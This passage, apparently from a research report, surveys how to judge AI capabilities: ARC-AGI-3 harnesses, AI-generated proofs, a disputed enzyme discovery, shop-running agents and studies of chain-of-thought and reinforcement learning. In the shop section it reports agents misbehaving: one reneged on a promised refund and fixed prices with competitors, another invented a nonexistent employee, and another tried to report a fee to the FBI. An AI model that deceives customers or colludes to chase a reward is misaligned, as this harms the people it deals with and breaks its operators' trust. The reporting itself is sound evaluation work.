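Tufa Labs won the competition with a score of 72.56%. That score is not comparable with the others because competition entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so they cannot use the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that had to compress an open model to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. That entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, a provisional ranking that is separate from the set of public games.

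### Rules written as programs

The near-perfect scores on the public games in July came from harnesses built around a particular way of playing. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), the harness, called Schema, has the model write the rules of the game as a program, often called a world model. Given the current state of the game and an action, the program predicts the next state. If f is the program, s the state and a the action, the program fits the evidence when

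$$f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1}$$

for every turn t so far.

Suppose an agent's program contains the rule that the right-hand key moves a block one cell. On turn 12, the block slides three cells and stops at a wall. The program predicts the wrong grid for that turn, so the agent has to change the rule, perhaps so that the block slides until it hits something. It then reruns the program on all the earlier turns to check that the new rule fits them too. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the agent can use it to search for a winning sequence of moves, and the simulated moves don't count against its score.

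Retrodict, one of the systems on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes any more actions based on it. This check would have exposed the teleporting theory in the earlier ka59 run if at least one recorded click had a different result from the one the theory predicted. Memory without such a check could have preserved the mistake. Frieder's agent also records the hypotheses it has ruled out, which should help a model like GPT-5.5 that keeps returning to old ideas.

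A program that fits the record can still be wrong, because early in a game many different rules explain the few moves the agent has made. A rule for sliding blocks may fail when the next level has two blocks that collide. Goals are harder to check than movements, because an agent gets clear evidence about the goal only when it completes a level. The agent therefore has to choose actions that would distinguish between its remaining theories.

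GPT-6 Astra did something similar, though its harness did not require it. Its notes tracked objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8, 10 and 1 identify coloured mechanisms or lengths. When ARC Prize ran the model in PRO-LONG, a different harness that let it run code, the model wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against what happened.

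Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents that also draws on the PRO-LONG research, produced 734 scripts across the 25 public games. Its harness keeps the full history in a log outside the context window and retrieves only the relevant parts. The PRO-LONG research found that this approach used between a sixth and a quarter of the billed tokens that Schema and another specialised harness needed for similar scores.

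Writing the rules as a program works especially well for these games because they are deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one exact program can capture all the rules. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit

NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, and argues that system design can produce top performance where the model alone does not. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the harness caused the improvement. But this doesn't establish that the harness supplied the ability, because the model may already have had it. A harness can hide an existing ability by deleting the model's memory, or make up for a missing one by providing a strategy.

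The two settings OpenAI changed are general ones. They contain nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products and in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but not harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. A score with such general settings is a better estimate of what the model can do, because the human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

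Schema is closer to the second kind because its designers chose the method, although it is a general one that scientists also use. They had the model identify objects, write rules, test them and plan with them. The 99% score also depended on second attempts. Opus 4.8 played every game first, then the stronger Fable 5 replayed those with scores below 80, and only the better result for each game counted. ARC Prize did not verify the score.

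Scores rose sharply with newer models even when the settings were similar. With retained reasoning and compaction at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on the harder semi-private ones. On the Standard harness, the best semi-private score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. Harness changes cannot explain either increase, so the newer models must be much better at working out unfamiliar games. The gap between Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 98.6%, shows that it also depended heavily on keeping a good record of its earlier work.

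The same evidence suggests that some of what special harnesses provided in July had become part of the model by September. The *ARC-AGI-3* report predicted this in April, citing chains of thought, which began as a prompting method and later became part of the training of OpenAI's o1. An evaluator choosing an agent for practical work should use the best available harness, since the customer will use it too. A harness with memory but no advice about how to play is better for finding out what the model contributes.

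### Whether hidden games prevent preparation

ARC Prize says that because it keeps some of the games hidden, "these games can't be memorized". This is true of the individual hidden games, as long as none leak. The public games can be memorized, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions, to show that a perfect score there requires no intelligence.

But developers can prepare for a type of game without seeing the hidden examples. They could have a model invent thousands of similar games, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. While solving one of the grid puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the prompt did not mention the code or name the test. The model must have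 learned the code in training, though this does not show that it was trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. OpenAI openly trained the early version of o3 on the public puzzles.

The 2026 competition is evidence that preparation can help on hidden games. Teams built their agents for ARC-AGI-3 and scored above 70% with much smaller models than the commercial ones. An experiment before the launch had mixed results. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the results show that such harnesses carry over to some unseen games but not others, although ARC Prize concludes that they do not carry over.

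Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much practice GPT-6 Astra had with games like these. The company had five months between the release of the public games and ARC Prize's tests, and it advertises the 99.9% score in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes narrow preparation less useful. There is also some evidence that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had ability outside this format. It won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended, although the first game in the series is well known.

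The scores are still meaningful after preparation, because a model that has practised on a thousand invented games still has to work out the next one. People also bring years of experience with puzzles and video games to the test. But action efficiency ignores earlier experience, which Chollet's 2019 measure of intelligence takes into account. If Astra needed a million practice games to learn a new one in fewer moves than a person, it would be less intelligent than that person by Chollet's definition, despite its higher action efficiency.

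Two further tests would help separate preparation from general ability. Models from before March had less opportunity to train on the format, so running them with a provider adapter would show how much of their failure was due to lost memory. Testers could also present the hidden games in an unfamiliar form, such as a grid of hexagons or a list of objects and positions, and have people play both versions to check that the new form is no harder to read. If the models then needed many more actions but people did not, the models' earlier efficiency probably depended on practice with the usual grid.

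## Judging agents on open research problems and real businesses

A game with hidden rules may still resemble games that a model practised on. Solving an open research problem is stronger evidence that a model can reason about unanticipated situations, because the answer cannot have been in its training data. However, a model that proves an old conjecture may have assembled the proof from published methods, as human mathematicians often do.

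Evaluators also need to check that the problem was unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of Paul Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, found that the model had only located solutions already in the literature, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years*. First Proof, a challenge that OpenAI attempted in February 2026, avoids this mistake by using ten research problems whose human answers nobody had published, as The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* explains.

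### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each constraint links two variables, and each value of one variable allows only one value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, a program can find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard once a few constraints have to fail. Roughly, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

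The proof converts 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into unique games. The conversion works for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, as Xie explains in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 results from the release. If the logic problem has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the game's constraints; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a δ fraction. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

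Proofs of this type encode answers redundantly, add random noise and test the result. The noise must be mild enough that an honest encoding almost always passes, but strong enough to expose a dishonest one. According to Xie, the model built a new code and a new kind of noise that meet both requirements. It could then finish the proof with an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra. In 2018, other researchers proposed changing the test instead, but they could not fit the more complicated tests together.

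Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years, also singled out the code, calling it "completely new", "bizarre" and unlike the codes that specialists normally use. Moshkovitz wrote this in messages that Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The judgement was provisional, because Moshkovitz wrote the messages on the day the paper was released, when no one seemed to have understood the whole proof, and found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. Xie's verdict of "new" agrees with this judgement but is also provisional, because it came from AI readings and literature searches. Neither judgement is a full history of the idea.

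The timing suggests that the model did not draw on a manuscript by Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students. They had proved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which a value may match up to four values of the other variable instead of one. On 11 September Minzer heard rumours that OpenAI had proved the full conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). The MIT group posted its 95-page manuscript three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). If the rumours were right, the model had its proof before the manuscript was public. It still relied on years of published work by Minzer and others.

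### The matrix multiplication exponent

The second proof concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which is about n^ω for the fastest possible method. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3. Volker Strassen lowered that bound to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 it was about 2.371. OpenAI's October proof lowered it to 2.25.

The argument starts with multiplying two polynomials that have three coefficients each. Multiplying every pair of coefficients takes nine multiplications, but five are enough, because the product has only five coefficients and its values at five points determine it. A program can evaluate both polynomials at five points, multiply the two values at each point and work backwards to the coefficients. For polynomials with *a* coefficients each, this takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications instead of *a*².

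To get from polynomials to matrices, the proof uses Strassen's theory of numerical scores for such tasks. A score never exceeds the number of multiplications a task needs. Suppose a score gives n-by-n matrix multiplication the value $n^{3t}$, and let P(a) be its value for the polynomial task, averaged over the task's symmetric versions and raised to the power 1/t. The five-point trick limits P(a) from above. Two ways of breaking a polynomial multiplication into smaller tasks limit it from below, and together they give

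$$a^{4/3} \leq P(a) \leq (2a-1)^{1/t}$$

This can hold for very large a only if 4/3 ≤ 1/t, which means 3t is at most 9/4. In Strassen's theory, ω is the largest possible value of 3t, so ω is also at most 9/4.

Several groups of specialists quickly re-proved the bound. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) credit the original proof with "new ideas" and extend it from the complex numbers to every number system in which division works. They also show that its ingredients cannot give a better bound. OpenAI's argument shows that fast methods exist but does not construct one. Rafael Pass gave a construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026).

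Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, identify a central step that turns calculations that share one input into independent ones. Earlier methods kept at most one of the calculations that shared a variable, whereas the new step keeps them all and loses only a factor of five. Xie traced each of its components to older work but found no earlier combination like it. Xie also found that the overall argument follows a template in a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which OpenAI's manuscript does not cite. This proof looks more like a new combination of known tools than the Unique Games proof does, and that may be why experts understood it within weeks.

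On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that a faster method would make it possible to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, until it was smaller than companion papers show it can be. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have been wrong.

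### How much people steered

People can steer a proof by choosing the problem, hinting at a method, building the harness or selecting which attempts to publish. Xie reports that the model behind the Unique Games proof took up the conjecture as a subgoal while working on a prompt about the limits of a standard approximation method. By this account, people gave the model a closely related question but did not choose the conjecture as its target.

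OpenAI has disclosed less about most of the other results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced ten summaries of the model's reasoning across 372 groups of results, along with estimates of the computation used and statistics on how many problems the model attempted. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That leaves little room for people to guide the model at length during a run, but it does not show how they worded the prompts or how many runs they discarded.

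Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives a clearer account of a different AI proof. Turturean chose the problem and built the harness in which instances of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, tested them and supervised one another. Every research paper that credits an AI system should include a statement like this, ideally with the prompts and the number of failed runs.

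### The CRISPR-like enzyme

One result from biology is harder to judge. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that cuts DNA, and researchers have adapted it to edit genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026),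 Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

The overlap has at least three possible explanations. Both groups may have found the same system independently, which is plausible because it exists in nature and anyone can search for it. The Copenhagen work may have reached the model through training, despite Anthropic's denial. Or people may have pointed the agents toward the right part of the database, with or without knowing about Copenhagen. Different records would test each one:

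- The dates on which the Copenhagen team shared its work, Anthropic stopped collecting training data and the search began. If collection stopped before the team shared anything, the model cannot have learned the finding from those conversations.
- A search of the training data by an outside auditor, for DNA sequences and distinctive phrases from the Copenhagen drafts.
- The prompts, messages and trajectories from the 21-hour search. These would show when the agents turned to this enzyme system and whether a person had just intervened.
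- Repeated searches with the same weights and database but only a general instruction. If most of them find the system, the result did not depend on a hint during the original run.

The last check cannot detect a leak through training, because the same weights would carry the same leaked information. Running a model from before the Copenhagen conversations would help if that model succeeded, but a failure might only mean that the older model is less capable.

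The Copenhagen team found the system first, but if the records showed no human guidance and no leak, the agents' independent discovery would be as good evidence of their ability as if no one had found it before them. Evidence of human guidance would weaken the claim about autonomy, and a leak would remove most of the evidence of discovery. None of these checks would establish what the enzymes do, which takes laboratory work, whereas a computer can check a formal proof almost at once.

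### Agents as shopkeepers

There is no quick way to check how well an agent runs a business. The bank balance is exact, but it reflects decisions only after a delay and combines the effects of many decisions with luck.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to *Project Vend* (2025), the agent could search the web, contact suppliers, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

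The agent handled some unexpected requests well. It found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and set up a service for special orders. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After someone asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When a customer pointed this out, it recognised the problem and announced an end to the discounts, but resumed them within days.

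The strangest failure began when the agent cited a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to contact security. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was 1 April and wrongly deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke.

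Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent also got customer records, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a second agent acting as its chief executive. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The agent still made mistakes with unusual proposals. For example, both agents supported agreeing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

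A similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did much worse. Reporters talked it into giving away its stock and buying a PlayStation, and used forged board documents to suspend its chief-executive agent. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reported a loss of hundreds of dollars.

### Simulated businesses

Simulations let testers run the same business repeatedly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and must find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, while one person who tried the task once reached $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In one failed run, the agent decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report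 the charge to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the context window filled up, so lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

Andon Labs later released a harder version that simulates a year, with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result at that time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The agent promised a refund, then chose not to pay it, and agreed with competitors to fix prices. Its prompt included an instruction to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. An evaluator who looked only at the balance would count this as good management, so evaluators have to read the trajectories too.

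### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. The autumn's proofs and the shops' losses seem to fit this description. So does METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by the models it tested were useful, although those models' time horizons on software tasks were growing quickly.

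There are good reasons to expect some gap. A quick check supplies a reward for training, and also lets people discard failures. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of finding a proof on each attempt. The chance that all of 44 independent attempts fail is

$$0.9^{44} \approx 0.01$$

so the model will find a proof 99% of the time, and a proof checker will pick it out. Now suppose an agent avoids serious mistakes on nine days out of ten. By the same calculation, it has a 1% chance of getting through 44 days without one. Mathematicians can ignore the bad attempts, but a shop has to pay for its bad days. Part of the gap therefore comes from how people count success, and would exist even for a model with the same reliability at both tasks.

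The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The office shops ran on models from 2025, whereas OpenAI began training the model behind the October proofs on 28 August 2026, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Comparing them therefore exaggerates the difference. The shops also improved, from a steady loss to mostly profitable weeks, and progress in making money can't be measured on the same scale as progress in proving theorems.

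Poor open-ended judgement was not the only cause of the shops' losses. In the first phase, the agent had no convenient record of what it had paid for its stock, which would lead many people to misprice it. The second phase introduced better tools and better models together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Unlike most shops' customers, Anthropic's employees and the newspaper's reporters enjoyed trying to trick the agent, including with forged board documents. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made the agent too willing to give discounts, which would be a problem of priorities more than of reasoning.

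These failures point to a weakness in keeping to a sensible decision over time, which missing records and poor tools cannot fully explain. The agent brought back the employee discount even though it had information showing that nearly all its customers were employees. Some runs of the simulated vending machine also collapsed, though no human pranksters were involved.

A fairer comparison would give one current model both open research problems and a shop to run. The shop should have complete records and ordinary customers, and a human manager should run a similar shop with the same tools and budget. Testers could remove the records or introduce dishonest customers, one change at a time, and repeat the comparison with each new model. If the agent kept falling further behind the human manager as its proofs improved, that would be good evidence for a growing gap.

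## Tracing an ability to training and internal mechanisms

A new proof or a profitable shop does not show how the model arrived at its decisions. Suppose a model must recognize strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and it trains on every string of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A model that memorizes those two strings gives the same answers on the training data as one that compares the two counts. The two models differ only on longer strings such as 000111. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* to show that perfect answers on the training data do not determine which rule a model has learned.

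Longer strings would be conclusive only if they were absent from the training data, and outsiders cannot check that for a commercial model. Researchers can instead train a model on data they wrote themselves, or examine a trained network's internal mechanisms and alter them.

### From A to B to C

Suppose a model learns to translate English words into French and French words into German, and its training data contains no English–German pairs. A tester then asks for the German for "dog". If the model writes "chien" and then "Hund", it has combined two steps it learned separately. If it writes "chien" and stops, it has only repeated the English-to-French task it was trained on. If it writes "Hund" at once, it must have made the connection inside the network, because it had no pair to recall. An ordinary language model could have recalled the pair, since the web is full of English–German dictionaries,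 so its answering "Hund" would not be evidence that it had combined the two steps.

The three languages come from *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026). Combining steps in this way is called compositional generalization, and it can fail even when each step is correct, because an intermediate result may leave out information the next step needs. For example, the French word "glace" can mean a mirror or ice. A model that translates "mirror" as "glace" and then translates only the French word into German may answer "Eis", which means ice.

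### "Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a composition test using strings of letters. One operation, F1, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Small models trained from scratch learned to apply two operations in a row and to write the intermediate string before the answer.

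The models were perfect on pairs of operations they had trained on. When they were trained on F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1 but tested on F2–F2, they got the whole solution right only 0.01% of the time. They always produced the correct intermediate string but almost never the correct final answer. This may be because F1 always followed an initial F2 in the training data, so a model could fit the data perfectly by applying F1 after F2 regardless of the prompt.

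In another test, models trained only on F1–F2 had to do F2–F1. They got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could reach the correct answer by carrying out the familiar sequence. With operations whose order matters, the models got nothing right.

The researchers also changed the length of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on every string of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. The researchers changed the format too, by inserting, deleting or replacing some of the symbols in the prompt.

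An obvious objection is that these models were small, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on the same kind of data:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs of operations | 100% | 100% |
| A new pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
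| Familiar pairs, 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Familiar pairs, 30% noise in the prompt | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The larger models failed in much the same way, so size alone does not explain the results. A better objection is that some tests required the models to apply an operation that had never appeared in training, and no learner could know what "F2" meant without an example. Replacing a letter in the string also removes information needed for the answer, so part of the drop under noise is not evidence about reasoning.

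The mathematical argument in the paper is weaker than it looks, too. It bounds the expected loss on the test problems by

$$R_{\text{test}} \leq R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 to 1. If no test problem could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is twice the largest possible loss. The bound therefore permits failure on new problems without predicting it.

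The experiments show that a model can write plausible steps without carrying out the operations it names, but not that chains of thought in general are a mirage. Adding a tiny share of examples of the missing operations, about 0.015%, was enough for the models to learn them quickly.

### When learned steps recombine

Liang and colleagues got much better results from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than either of those in the table. They fine-tuned it on sequences of symbols with five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. After training only on three-step problems, it solved 79.3% of nine-step problems when it wrote out the steps and 5.1% when it did not. In another version, reversal appeared in single-step examples but in none of the longer ones. The model still solved 87.1% of nine-step problems with written steps, compared with 5.5% without them.

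Two features of the training probably explain the contrast with the letter experiments. In the second version, the model practised each operation alone, so it could learn what the operation did regardless of which others came before or after it. After every step, it also wrote down the current sequence and the remaining operations. When the researchers removed this record from the training examples, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

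Liang and colleagues explain the success by the reuse of a single step predictor. If a task has T steps of k tokens each, and R_i is the expected loss on step i, then the expected loss on the final answer satisfies

$$R_{\text{final}} \leq \frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where B is again the largest possible loss. The idea behind it is simple. A chain can go wrong only if some step is the first to go wrong, so the chance of any error is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Doubling the number of equally reliable steps doubles the bound, and the model never has to see a complete solution in training.

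The guarantee requires each intermediate state to contain everything the next step needs, and the individual steps to resemble the training steps even though their combination is new. If the steps differ from those in training, the bound gains an extra term for the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues' F2–F2 test did not meet the second condition, because no training example applied F2 to a string that F2 had just produced. The analysis also assumes that the model learns from worked steps, so it does not cover reinforcement learning.

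Having too much context to read can prevent a model from learning a reusable step. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a small six-layer model to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One version read the entire chain of thought at every step. The other opened a fresh context for each subproblem and returned only the answer, much as a coding agent delegates work to a second instance. Both were nearly perfect on problems no longer than those in training. On problems with solutions 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the version with isolated subproblems scored 99.6%, while the version that read the entire chain scored 14.2%.

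The researchers then planted a shortcut in the training data by making a value returned deep inside the calculation always match the final answer. In the test, the two no longer matched. The version that read everything fell to 7.0% accuracy and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The version with isolated subproblems had no access to that value when it wrote the answer, and its accuracy was 87.3%. This is direct evidence of what caused the errors, which tests on commercial models can rarely provide. Isolation helps only if the subproblems are familiar, and in these experiments the training data already marked where each one began and ended.

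### Training data that favours steps

How often a worked solution restates the current state of the problem also affects what a model learns. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations. Some training solutions gave the new equation after each operation, and others listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides".

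| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Operations with the new equation after each one | 97.3% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Answer only | 56.4% |

Writing steps without the intermediate equations was barely better than writing no steps. On questions about stories, a model that tracked who believed what scored 86.6%, while one that retold the story at nearly the same length scored 43.8%, so extra length does not explain the advantage either.

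Part of the explanation is that there can be far fewer transitions between steps than complete solutions. Suppose a solution passes through ten stages with three possible states at each, and any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, complete solutions, but only 81 transitions. If the next step depends only on the current state, a model that has learned the 81 transitions can produce every solution. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of random solutions needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the possible solutions is at most the number of transitions divided by ε. Covering 95% in this example therefore takes at most 81/0.05, or 1,620, solutions on average. If the next step depends on the entire history, the model has no such short list to learn and has to rely on statistical resemblance.

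Larger models seem to use this structure on real problems. The researchers restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and their most recent tokens. With about a tenth of a typical chain of thought visible, both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on school mathematics and 80% on competition mathematics. Qwen3-14B solved almost none of these problems when given a similar number of randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, which shows that recency mattered.

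### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The models in these experiments learned from worked solutions. Reinforcement learning may work differently, and researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had a single try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version within 128 tries.

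An invented example shows how this crossover can happen. Suppose a base model solves every problem 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60% of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest. Its score on a single try rises from 5% to 54%. With 64 tries, however, the base model solves

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

of the problems, while the trained model is stuck at 60%. Training has made success much more reliable and narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

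Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-mathematics questions that a base model rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains of thought, raised its success rate no matter how many tries it was given. Distillation can thus bring in methods from the stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning has to start from the model's own attempts.

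Their further claim, that the base model already contained all the trained model's reasoning, rests on weaker evidence. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model, using 16 solutions to each of two problems. Perplexity is lower when the base model gives the tokens higher probabilities, but it averages over the whole solution, so it can be low even if some tokens are very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives 960 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 each and the other 40 a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 1.21, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the chance of making all 40 unlikely choices is 1 in 10⁴⁰. The base model might reach the answer by another route, but low perplexity does not show that it would produce this solution.

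*What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests that a small share of token choices accounts for most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. It tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 competition problems, where reinforcement learning had raised single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the results worse, although the trained model often wrote it before checking its work.

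The crossover appeared here too, with the base model solving 61.6% at 256 tries and the trained model 61.4%. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5%, so the trained model's choices were more useful than its own score at 256 tries suggests. But the mixture used both models at every step, so this result does not prove that training created solutions the base model could not have produced.

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from problems where the base model fails every time. ProRL, a longer training run by Liu and colleagues (2025), improved results on letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe* with their DELTA problem set. They turned an old video game about sorting robots into a new programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model never succeeded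 in 128 tries.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also identifies this obstacle. Sun and colleagues overcame it by first rewarding the model for each test case its program passed, then rewarding only complete solutions. After the switch, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

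Training seems to have assembled a new procedure from existing parts rather than made an existing habit slightly more common. Even so, 128 failures on each of 100 test puzzles would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 4,000. The partial rewards worked only because the model could already write programs that passed some of the tests. In the wider experiments, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of what they had learned, but still did badly when a problem required a qualitatively different approach.

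The two sides disagree partly about what "new" means. If a solution depends on 20 choices in a row, a model that gets each one right half the time succeeds about once in a million tries, while one that gets each right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time. The first model could already make every correct choice, but no practical number of tries would make it reliable. For standard mathematics problems, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. DELTA shows that reinforcement learning can do more when it also rewards partial successes. These experiments all used fairly small open models, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models without access to their base versions.

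### Looking inside the network

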